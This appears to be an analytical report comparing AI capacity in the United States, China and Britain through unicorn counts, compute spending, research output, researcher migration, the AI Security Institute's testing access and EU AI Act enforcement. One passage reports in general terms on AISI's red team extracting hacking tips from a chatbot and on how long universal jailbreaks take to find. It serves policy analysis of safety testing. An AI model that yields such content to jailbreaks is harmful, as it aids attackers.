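China's leading developers are in four cities. The table's Hurun figures are from CIW's *Hurun 2026* (2026) and cover start-ups of every kind. In the second set, the figures for the Chinese cities are from eHangzhou's *China ranks second globally with 416 unicorn firms, report shows* (2026), and those for London are from the data company Dealroom, as reported by Reuters (2026). The last column is from Dealroom's *The Global Tech Ecosystem Index 2026* (2026).

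| City | Leading AI developers | Start-ups worth $1 billion or more, by Hurun | The same, by another count | Dealroom's world rank for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic | 222 | no figure | 1 (whole Bay Area) |
| Beijing | ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot, Zhipu | 86 | 116 | 8 |
| Shanghai | MiniMax, StepFun | 74 | 65 | 13 |
| London | Google DeepMind | 60 | 138 | 7 |
| Shenzhen | Tencent, Huawei | 44 | 43 | below 20 |
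| Hangzhou | Alibaba, DeepSeek | 25 | 20 | below 20 |

Beijing is China's main AI centre, but it is less dominant than San Francisco is in the United States. Hangzhou has less than a third as many billion-dollar start-ups as Beijing, yet two of China's strongest AI developers are based there.

Dealroom's ranking is a poor guide to frontier AI. It puts Paris third and Toronto-Waterloo sixth, both ahead of Beijing, and leaves Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, out of the top 20. The main ranking is based on venture capital, company valuations, growth and links with universities, among other things. Alibaba's spending on models wouldn't count as venture capital, and DeepSeek raised little or no venture capital for years.

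London's figures vary even more. Dealroom counts 138 unicorns there and Hurun counts 60. Dealroom probably includes companies that have since gone public or been acquired. Investment figures also conflict. Prosus' *European AI Report 2026* (2026) puts 2025 investment in London's AI start-ups at $7.1 billion, more than Stanford gives for the whole of Britain. The two most likely define an AI company differently.

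Even Hurun's own release wrongly describes Hangzhou as the home of both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Moonshot is headquartered in Beijing.

### Counting unicorns

A unicorn is a start-up worth $1 billion or more, and people often compare countries by how many they have. The United States has the most by any count. The CB Insights figures below are from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, and the Crunchbase figures are from IT Edge News (2026).

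| Tracker | Date | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | September 2025 | 718 | 158 | 57 |
| Hurun | June 2026 | 806 | 381 | 70 |
| Crunchbase | August 2026 | 938 | 310 | 80 |
| Hurun, AI companies only | June 2026 | 132 | 47 | 9 |

The trackers roughly agree about America and Britain but not about China. CB Insights finds 158 Chinese unicorns, Hurun finds 381, and the Chinese count reported by eHangzhou is 416. America has 4.5 times as many unicorns as China according to CB Insights, but only about twice as many according to Hurun. The counts are dated up to nine months apart, but Hurun's Chinese total rose by only 38 in a year, so timing explains little of the difference. Hurun is based in Shanghai and may know about more Chinese companies.

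It is also unclear which companies count as AI companies. Gil counted 97 generative AI unicorns. Hurun counted 215 AI unicorns, including the American weapons maker Anduril, and also gives a total of 582 that have something to do with AI. Counts of unicorns across all industries are even less relevant to AI, because China's ten most valuable include a fast-fashion retailer, a drone maker and two phone companies.

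Many of the valuations are old because private companies have no market price, so trackers usually rely on what investors paid in the last funding round. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) found that more than half of all unicorns were dormant and still had valuations from years earlier. Hurun left the value of 903 of its 1,603 companies unchanged in 2026. According to Gil, about 60% of the companies that were unicorns at the end of 2021 still count as unicorns but have raised no money since. Some of them would probably be worth less than $1 billion if they had to find new investors.

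Counting unicorns also gives each one equal weight. Anthropic gained $904 billion in value in the year to June 2026, about 18 times what DeepSeek is worth, but this didn't change the American count. Granola, a London company worth $1.5 billion, adds as much to Britain's count as Anthropic does to America's. By the values in Chadha's article, Anthropic and OpenAI make up over 60% of the total value of the world's 215 AI unicorns.

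### The developers that unicorn counts miss

A company stops being a unicorn when it goes public, which is usually a sign of success. Hurun's chairman joked that a city's ideal number of unicorns would be zero, because all of them had gone public. Over the year, 26 Chinese companies left Hurun's list this way, including Zhipu and the AI chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX. China's count would have been higher if they had stayed private.

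The American count also falls by one whenever a company on the list goes public, however much the company is worth. SpaceX left the list in June 2026, when it was worth 16 trillion yuan (about $2.4 trillion), more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Anthropic will leave too if it goes ahead with its own share offering.

Part of a larger company normally counts as a unicorn only if it has its own valuation. Hurun does include Top Toy, a toy shop chain that belongs to the listed retailer Miniso. Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have no separate valuation, so they are not on the list.

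Hurun's rule admits companies founded since 2000 that are worth at least $1 billion and haven't gone public. Applied to ten leading developers, it gives this result:

| Developer | Position in June 2026 | On Hurun's list? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, $852 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | Private, $965 billion | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | No |
| Meta | Public company | No |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a public company | No |
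| ByteDance | Private, $480 billion | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Private, $50 billion | Yes |
| Moonshot | Private, $20 billion | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Public company | No |
| Zhipu | Public company, $140 billion | No |

The unicorn count leaves out five of these ten developers. Of the other five, three are Chinese, two are American and none are British, so a reader who saw only the count might think China was ahead. If Tencent replaced Moonshot among the ten, China and America would have two unicorns each, and the count would leave out six developers.

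A version of this table made a year earlier would also have left out DeepSeek, which joined Hurun's list only in 2026, more than a year after R1 made it famous.

### Who can pay for frontier training?

According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. These sums cover training, research and serving customers, all of which a frontier developer has to pay for. OpenAI spent more on compute that year than the total private investment in Chinese AI companies.

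Capital spending is the best guide to whether a large company could pay a bill like that. Alibaba's was 67.7 billion yuan, or about $10 billion, between April and June 2026. At that rate, it could match OpenAI's 2025 bill in about five months if it spent everything on AI. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent $164.9 billion in the same three months, an average of about four times as much per company as Alibaba.

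Capital spending is also an imperfect measure. Amazon's figure includes warehouses. OpenAI rents its chips from companies such as Microsoft, so adding OpenAI's compute bill to Microsoft's capital spending can count the cost of the same chips twice. A dollar also buys less computing power in China because of the export controls.

China's capital spending is growing slightly faster than America's. It should roughly double in 2026, while America's rises by 86%. At those rates China would need about 18 years to catch up, but neither country could sustain those rates for nearly that long.

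Profits and sales help show whether a company can keep spending. Alibaba's profit fell 75% in the same quarter that its capital spending rose 75%, and it then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI. Baidu's quarterly profit was only about $340 million. Goldman Sachs estimates that China's large cloud companies earn 90 to 95% of their revenue at home, where developers keep cutting prices and few people pay for chatbots.

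Lee gives another sign of weak demand in China. InnoLight, a Chinese company that makes parts for connecting machines in data centres, roughly tripled its foreign sales in the first half of 2026, while its sales in mainland China grew by 7.7%. A chip shortage could also explain the difference, since a data centre that can't get chips doesn't need parts to connect them.

Revenue and the ability to raise money matter most for start-ups. American start-ups are far ahead on both, but they depend on investors staying confident. Global AI funding fell from $237.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $149.5 billion in the second, when 89% of the money went into rounds of at least $100 million, according to CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026). PwC's *Global Top 100 Unicorns* (2026) says that valuations increasingly include a premium for investors' fear of missing out. If that fear faded, OpenAI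 and Anthropic would have to cover their spending from revenue, while Google could keep funding its models from advertising.

A high valuation helps a company only if it can raise cash by selling shares. Zhipu was worth about $140 billion in June, though Epoch's last revenue figure was $53 million a year. Even if revenue had grown tenfold since then, investors would be paying more than 260 times revenue. Zhipu could raise billions at that price, but the price may not last.

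Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can all pay for frontier training now. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably can too, and a lack of chips limits them more than a lack of money. DeepSeek and Moonshot would struggle to pay computing costs like OpenAI's in 2025, which were equal to over 80% of Moonshot's valuation in June. In Britain, Google DeepMind can draw on Google's money, but no independent company has comparable funding. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion, which would have covered less than four weeks of OpenAI's 2025 computing costs.

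## Research papers, patents and researchers

China publishes more AI papers than the United States, gets six times as many AI patents and now has more lead authors at the field's biggest conference, but its models are not ahead. The American companies that can pay for frontier training keep most of their research secret, so papers are a poor guide to who is leading now. The number of researchers in each country may be a better guide to who could lead in the 2030s.

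### Papers, citations and patents

The conference figures below are from The Economist, as reprinted by the bank MUFG. They count papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, by where the first author works. The other figures come from Stanford HAI, which often gives no separate figure for Britain.

| Measure | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | no figure (Europe 11.1%) |
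| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | no figure (Europe 19.5%) |
| Part in the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | 9 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | no figure (Europe 3.0%) |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | no figure (Europe 4.2%) |
| First authors at NeurIPS, 2025 | 2,152 | 1,810 | 230 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 35 | 59 | 1 |

The shares in the first row are too low for every country, because Stanford couldn't assign 39% of the papers to any country. If those papers were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share would be about 29% and America's about 12%. Stanford also counts only papers in English, which probably leaves out more Chinese work than American.

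American papers were cited about one and a half times as often, on average, as Chinese ones. But China is catching up among the most influential papers. In 2021, American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited papers and Chinese institutions to 33. By 2024, the American figure had fallen to 46 and the Chinese figure had risen to 41. MUFG puts China ahead with 56 by adding Hong Kong's 15 papers to the mainland's 41. That counts a paper twice if it has authors in both places, so the true total is between 41 and 56, and it is unclear whether China has passed America.

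Digital Science, a London research company, found a bigger Chinese lead in July 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025), China published more in 2024 than the other three together. In Stanford's data, China's share of publications is 17.8%, slightly less than the 18.3% for Europe and America together. GovCon Exec reports that Digital Science also gives China over 40% of the world's "citation attention", about twice China's share of citations in Stanford's data. Digital Science and Stanford use different databases, and Stanford's unassigned papers probably explain part of the difference.

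Neither set of figures fully separates the countries. Ellis (2025) writes in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* that China is the top research partner of America, Britain and the European Union. Stanford credits a joint paper to every country with an author on it.

China's lead is largest in patents, which are also the weakest evidence. The 74.2% in the table is China's share of all AI patents granted in 2024, about 98,000 patents. Other figures count different things, such as MUFG's, which cover applications for generative AI patents that an office may still reject. MUFG says Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of these abroad, so most are never examined by a foreign office and give their owners no protection outside China.

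Stanford's comparison of America's 52% share of patent citations with its 12% share of patents is unfair to China. The citations go to patents granted since 2010, and America's share of patents was much larger for part of that time, reaching 43% in 2015. Older patents have also had longer to collect citations. A better comparison uses patents of the same age. About ten years after publication, 19% of American patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. That suggests a real difference in quality, though inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. American filings also often cite Chinese patents, so many Chinese patents must be of some use.

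### Two counts of notable models

Press reports disagree about how many notable models the United States and China produced in 2025 because Stanford published two counts. The first version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gave the United States 50 and China 30, and Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) used those numbers. The revised version gives 59 and 35. Both versions count entries in Epoch AI's database, the first as of February 12, 2026 and the second as of April 22. The later count is better because Epoch had added more models by then. With those additions, one of Stanford's charts shows the world total rising from 98 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, instead of falling to 95.

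By this measure, America's lead over China fell from about four to one to less than two to one in two years. Fudan University cites earlier counts of 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. Those counts come from older editions, though, and Epoch has probably added models from those years since.

The count treats every notable model as equal. Alibaba had 11 in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, although Anthropic's were generally more capable.

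Stanford's count of one notable model for Britain is hard to believe. Stanford says it credits a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there. Google had 14 notable models that year, and Epoch's database lists Google DeepMind's models under both America and Britain. If Stanford had applied its rule to all of Google's models, Britain's total would almost certainly be higher.

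### Britain per head

Britain looks much stronger when we adjust for population. The first two rows below divide the earlier figures by populations of about 1.4 billion for China, 340 million for the United States and 69 million for Britain. The other two rows are Stanford's own figures.

| Measure | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part in the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, per 100 million people | 2.9 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
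| First authors at NeurIPS 2025, per million people | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Leading AI authors and inventors in 2025, per 100,000 people | no figure | 64.8 | 49.6 |
| AI patents granted in 2024, per 100,000 people | 7.0 | 4.7 | 0.6 |

Britain is almost level with America in highly cited papers per person and far ahead of China, though some smaller countries do better still. Britain has the fourth-largest number of first authors at the NeurIPS conference, but per person it is about level with Canada and well behind Singapore, Switzerland, Israel, America and South Korea. Britain also ranks fourth in the total number of leading authors and inventors among the countries Stanford tracks, but twelfth per person.

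Britain's patent figure is tiny, perhaps partly because of how Stanford sorts patents. One of Stanford's charts lists the European Patent Office alongside countries, so British inventions patented there may not count as British.

Figures per head are a good measure of how well a country trains its people. They are less useful for judging whether it can build a frontier model, which takes a few hundred very good researchers and engineers whatever the country's population.

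### Why papers and models have come apart

Companies working without universities wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 and six in 2024. Over the same period, companies' share of notable models rose to more than 90%. Part of the fall in papers may be due to companies writing more of them with universities, since Stanford counts those separately. Google, for instance, contributed to seven of the 2024 papers.

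The leading American companies have become more secretive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Developers released the training code for very few of the notable models of 2025. Google published the Transformer in 2017 for anyone to use, but a company that made a similar discovery today might well try to keep it secret.

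Most AI papers aren't about frontier models. Of the roughly 258,000 published in 2024, about 34,000, or 13%, dealt with generative AI. Far more were about computer vision, which includes reading medical scans. Even among those who work on generative AI, few university researchers have enough chips to test a new way of training a very large model. Government institutions contributed to about a quarter of China's papers, twice the American proportion.

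Chinese researchers also have more reason to publish. The Economist points out that they often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and that Chinese companies, which release their models openly, may also be more willing to publish research. The American researchers missing from the count often work on the best models.

Other countries' results also suggest that the number of highly cited papers a country produces is only weakly related to its number of notable models. Australia contributed to 14 of the most-cited papers of 2024, more than Britain, but doesn't appear in Stanford's chart of notable models for 2025. South Korea produced eight notable models but isn't among the ten places Stanford lists for highly cited papers.

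Publication counts can still help predict some things. A country with many people who understand the latest methods can copy a new one quickly, which may be one reason Chinese developers stay only about six months behind. It also has more people who can use AI in ordinary businesses, which Jeffrey Ding thinks matters most. Daniel Hook, who runs Digital Science, expects China's trained workforce to produce a great many new companies. But we can't use the counts to predict which laboratory will make the next important discovery, especially if it doesn't publish the result.

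### Where leading researchers come from and work

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, began tracing the careers of NeurIPS authors in the late 2010s, using the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to their origin. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers were about 25% of the authors at the 2018 conference but only 9% of the much smaller group the organisers chose to give talks.

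The Economist repeated the exercise for 2025, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Most of the 2019 and 2022 figures below are from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the last row is from The Economist.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
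| First degree in the United States | 20% | no figure | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

These are shares of a fast-growing conference. It accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and attendance was more than six times that of 2015. America's share could therefore fall by almost half even if the number of researchers there did not fall.

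China is no longer weak among the very best papers either. AI World, which analysed every accepted paper, reports that a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers of 2025. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington led the other two. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported in May that mainland China and Hong Kong together had over half the papers at another global AI conference, compared with about 32% for America.

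American research also depends heavily on people from China. About 35% of the 2025 authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. When Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list. The Economist found that only 15% of the 483 people OpenAI credited on GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, but the 483 include marketing and design staff.

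China needs America's universities less than it used to. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China.

### Who stays in America

Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and were then working or studying at American institutions. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Usually about 90% of Chinese students who take doctorates in America have stayed, so 87% is close to normal.

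This is surprising, because the United States gave Chinese researchers many reasons to leave. From 2018 it restricted student visas, and prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of Chinese researchers at American universities, 42% felt that the US government was racially profiling them.

By contrast, The Economist reports that among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Both findings can be true, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group of people who already had careers in America by 2019, and younger researchers may be more willing to go home. The 28% may also exaggerate the change, because it covers only people who still publish. If a researcher moves from Stanford to OpenAI and stops writing papers, the share of returnees among the remaining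 authors rises even though nobody has returned to China.

A count of returnees also gives everyone equal weight, but one of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, has probably done more for Chinese AI than the other nine together. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back to China to found Moonshot.

Pay may explain some of the returns, but there is little good evidence. The Chinese government's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers over 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. That is a good salary in China, but few people would leave a leading American company for it. Chinese laboratories don't seem to publish comparable figures for pay or research staff, so it's hard to tell how well they compete for the best people. Returnees who spoke to The Economist mentioned a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families.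 Some also complained about long hours and fierce competition.

### Fewer new arrivals

America keeps most of its AI researchers but is attracting far fewer new ones. By Stanford's count, 89% fewer people who research or develop AI are moving there than in 2017, and 80% fewer than a year earlier. The accompanying chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which peaked at about 325 in 2022 and fell to 26 in 2025, so more people still arrived than left. If the percentages also measure net flow, some of the drop could come from more people leaving. The data doesn't identify researchers inside China, so it may miss many moves between China and the United States.

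The change will take years to show in the total. The chart gives an average over 12 months, so the figure of 26 is probably people per month, or about 310 a year. The dataset includes about 220,000 people in America, so even the 2022 peak added less than 2% a year. But if unusually many of the newcomers were outstanding researchers, losing them would hurt more than losing the same number of typical researchers.

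Britain gained AI researchers overall in 2025, despite the usual worry that it trains good ones and then loses them to better-paid jobs in America. Stanford found that about five more a month moved to Britain than left, a slightly faster gain than America's relative to the number already in each country. Britain's universities also seem strong. Just over half of its leading AI authors and inventors have doctorates, the highest proportion of any country in Stanford's data.

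That doesn't rule out a loss of the very best people, since a famous researcher who leaves and a new graduate who arrives cancel each other out. It also counts someone at Google DeepMind in London as working in Britain, although an American company employs them. A study that followed British-trained researchers, as Sheehan and Zhuang followed Chinese ones, would be much more informative.

### Will China's numbers tell in time?

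The Economist calculates that if the trend of the past decade continues, leading researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028. If outstanding people are equally common in both groups, China would then have twice as many of them too. Students make up 47% of AI researchers in China, compared with about 30% in the West, so many of China's researchers have their best years ahead. About two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share.

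The projected ratio of about two to one in 2028 may be too high, because China's share of authors is growing more slowly than before. A straight line through the 2022 and 2025 shares gives that ratio, with 46% of authors in China and 22% in America. However, China's share rose 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and only nine in the next three years. If its growth slows as much again, the ratio in 2028 will be closer to one and a half to one.

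Americans who doubt that this matters argue that researchers need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that having twice as many researchers would make China's progress up to 1.4 times as fast, other things being equal. That would help, but America's advantage in computing power is much larger. AI may also take over much of the research, in which case chips would matter even more and people less.

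The reply is convincing for the next few years, because a student who began a doctorate in 2025 will finish in about 2030, too late to affect a race that ends in 2028. It is weaker for the mid-2030s, when today's students will be running laboratories and China may have enough chips for their research.

If more talented students stayed in Beijing instead of moving to America, China would have more researchers and America fewer. Sheehan and Zhuang want the American government to offer research grants and more certainty about visas. Visa rules are easier to change than a power grid or a chip industry, so America could fix this weakness fairly quickly. But it would now have to persuade students who can do leading research without leaving China.

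## What the United Kingdom and other countries can influence

Britain has almost as many highly cited AI papers per person as America, but good research doesn't by itself give a country much say over how transformative AI arrives. Some people think only America and China have much say, because they have nearly all the chips, money and frontier models, and that everyone else will have to live with what they build. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, calls them a "Sino-American duopoly".

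Others reply that the United States and China both depend on outsiders. American AI chips need Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. China prints its best chips on older Dutch machines, which need Dutch maintenance. Companies from both countries also want to sell to the European Union's 450 million people.

A third country could influence transformative AI in three ways:

- It could build a frontier model itself.
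- It could delay or stop the countries and companies that build them.
- It could change how developers test and release their models.

Each country's influence depends partly on whether it can act without another country's permission. If the Netherlands can use its control over lithography machines only in ways the United States approves of, those machines give the United States more influence than they give the Netherlands.

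### What London decides at Google DeepMind

Britain's only frontier laboratory is Google DeepMind, and in August 2026 Google moved much of the authority over it to California. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nobody replaced him as chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

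Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View the year before. According to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*, Google confirmed to Reuters that he will have the final say on major decisions.

Hassabis still works in London. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that Hassabis would advise "across models and research" and continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, the drug company. As a founder with a Nobel Prize, Hassabis may have a lot of influence as an adviser, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai can overrule him.

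Google also moved about 90 people who work on responsible AI from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which is closer to its lobbyists. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models.

These changes seem to have had little to do with Britain. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and Google had lost one of Gemini's leaders to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. But the changes show that an owner can move authority over a laboratory to another country without asking the host country's government.

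The British government has little formal power over DeepMind. It gained the power to block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds in 2022, eight years after Google bought DeepMind. Parliament could regulate what DeepMind does in its London offices, but Google could move more of the work to California if the rules slowed the laboratory down. In practice, ministers rely on persuasion. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Hassabis on November 28 about the pace of AI progress.

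The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as "not home to any major AI developers". This is unfair to the researchers in London, but roughly right about who makes the decisions.

### Could Britain build one without Google?

Britain currently has too few chips to build a frontier model without Google. Isambard-AI, its most powerful public AI computer, would take almost nine years to do the computing that Epoch's database lists for Grok 4, if it ran at a third of its theoretical speed. All the public research computing that the government plans for 2030 could do it in about five months if it were used for nothing else, but Grok 4 will be five years old by then.

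Private data centres will add more chips in Britain, but their owners will choose the customers, and British start-ups don't have the money to outbid American companies for those chips. Ineffable Intelligence, the best funded of the new research companies, might need only a modest number of chips if David Silver's team finds a much better method. But that would take luck, and the government couldn't plan on it.

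Ough suggests a cheaper route, in which Britain would start from open-weight models and build far more data centres. Starting from an open model would save the cost of pre-training. But the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and about six months behind the frontier, and Britain would depend on Chinese companies to keep releasing new ones. This route could give Britain a useful model that it controlled, but probably not a frontier one.

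### The AI Security Institute

Britain has more influence over testing. The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, in November 2023. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, it has £360 million of government backing and about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

AISI's yearly budget is about £66 million ($88 million), according to the Mint column *AI oversight*. That is almost nine times what its American counterpart, CAISI, receives. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million. AISI is well funded for a government tester but has far less money than the companies it tests. Its yearly budget would have covered two days of OpenAI's computing costs in 2025.

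AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. For a long time it didn't seem to need this power. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later.

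By September this arrangement looked much less secure. Anthropic didn't give AISI a later restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and said only some American organisations had it. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted time to protect American systems before foreign partners saw the models.

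AISI had lost some access, but its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still test some other leading models early.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got access back after 17 days. They seem to be counting from the first press report of the request, so the interruption may have been longer. On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models. Asked whether the access would last, he said, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed." But he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

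AISI needed only six days to publish its first findings on Mythos Preview, so a delay of seventeen days could mean that it publishes its warnings after a model has gone on sale. The American official's reason also applies to Google, so the White House could ask Google to withhold a Gemini model from AISI, even if people in London had helped to build it.

### Has AISI changed what developers do?

AISI has probably made some models harder to misuse. Its "red team" tries to trick models into giving dangerous answers and tells the developers what worked. The team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Its leader, Xander Davies, says that companies try to fix the problems, report back and work with the team to strengthen their systems.

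Models have become harder to trick. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safety rules on almost any subject. By December 2025, after several generations of models, they needed several hours. AISI isn't responsible for all of this improvement, because the companies' own security teams would have fixed some of these weaknesses anyway.

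Repairing a safeguard is a fairly small change. There seems to be no public case of a company delaying or withdrawing a model because of something AISI found. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a company would have little reason to publicize it. But it means that AISI's influence over the most important decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model at all, depends on trust in private conversations that outsiders can't check.

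AISI may have had more effect on other testers than on developers. Several national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and the Trump administration has considered vetting models under rules that resemble the British approach in some ways.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more of this sort of work because it doesn't depend on early access to models. For example, AISI could help set requirements for private companies that test AI, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the ones that meet them. They also think AISI could be an "honest broker" between America and China because neither country runs it. China may find that less convincing now that Washington has shown it can interrupt AISI's work.

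### What Britain could agree or require

Burnham wants an international agreement on AI safety, which he calls the Manchester Compact, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check the developers' work. The public should get the benefits, and bad actors should not get access to AI. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

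A G20 agreement would cover nearly every frontier developer, because the United States and China are both members. But it would need both governments' support, and President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain will probably get voluntary standards at best. These could still be useful if companies adopt them to reassure customers, or if another government later writes them into law.

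Britain can also pass its own laws. The government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argues in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain shouldn't need permission and should consider making transparency a condition of doing business in the country.

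That would give AISI the legal backing it lacks. But a company might keep its best models out of Britain instead of complying, and a large American company could afford to lose a market of 69 million people for a while.

### The European Union and France

The European Union is a much harder market to give up than Britain, and it already has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for OpenAI would have been about $750 million at its revenue rate of early 2026. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or order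 its withdrawal from the European market.

The AI Office first used these powers on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent binding questions to some of the most advanced developers, which it didn't name, about how they secure their models, how they watch for misuse and whether outsiders test them. It asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but don't mean a company has broken the law. The Commission doesn't yet seem to have fined a model developer under the Act or taken a model off the market.

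American companies do change their behaviour when other European laws require it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July for breaking its digital markets rules. In September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services. This is a clearer example of changed conduct than any that AISI can offer, although changing a page of search results is much easier than making a frontier model safe.

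The EU's powers depend on companies wanting to sell there, and a developer can release a model late in Europe or not at all. The law also has much less power over models that a company keeps for its own research, like the unreleased ones that METR linked to Anthropic's acceleration. If those models lead to transformative AI, European officials may have no product to recall until the most important work is over.

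The Commission also has less testing experience than AISI. It is still building secure facilities for examining the most advanced models, and it was adding 38 people to the AI Office in the summer, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. British testers and European law would be stronger together, but Britain left the EU in 2020, and the two have no joint system for this.

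France has a say in European law and is home to Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own general-purpose models. Mistral is well behind the American and Chinese leaders, but it has its own management, so the French government can deal with it directly rather than through a parent company in California. France therefore has more control over Mistral than Britain has over its own, better laboratory. Neither advantage is enough to build a frontier model, and Mistral also depends on American chips.

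### The Dutch licences

Chip-making countries could slow the training of new models, which testers and regulators can't do. The Netherlands looks especially powerful because of ASML's lithography machines. The most advanced are EUV machines, while Chinese chipmakers use the older DUV machines.

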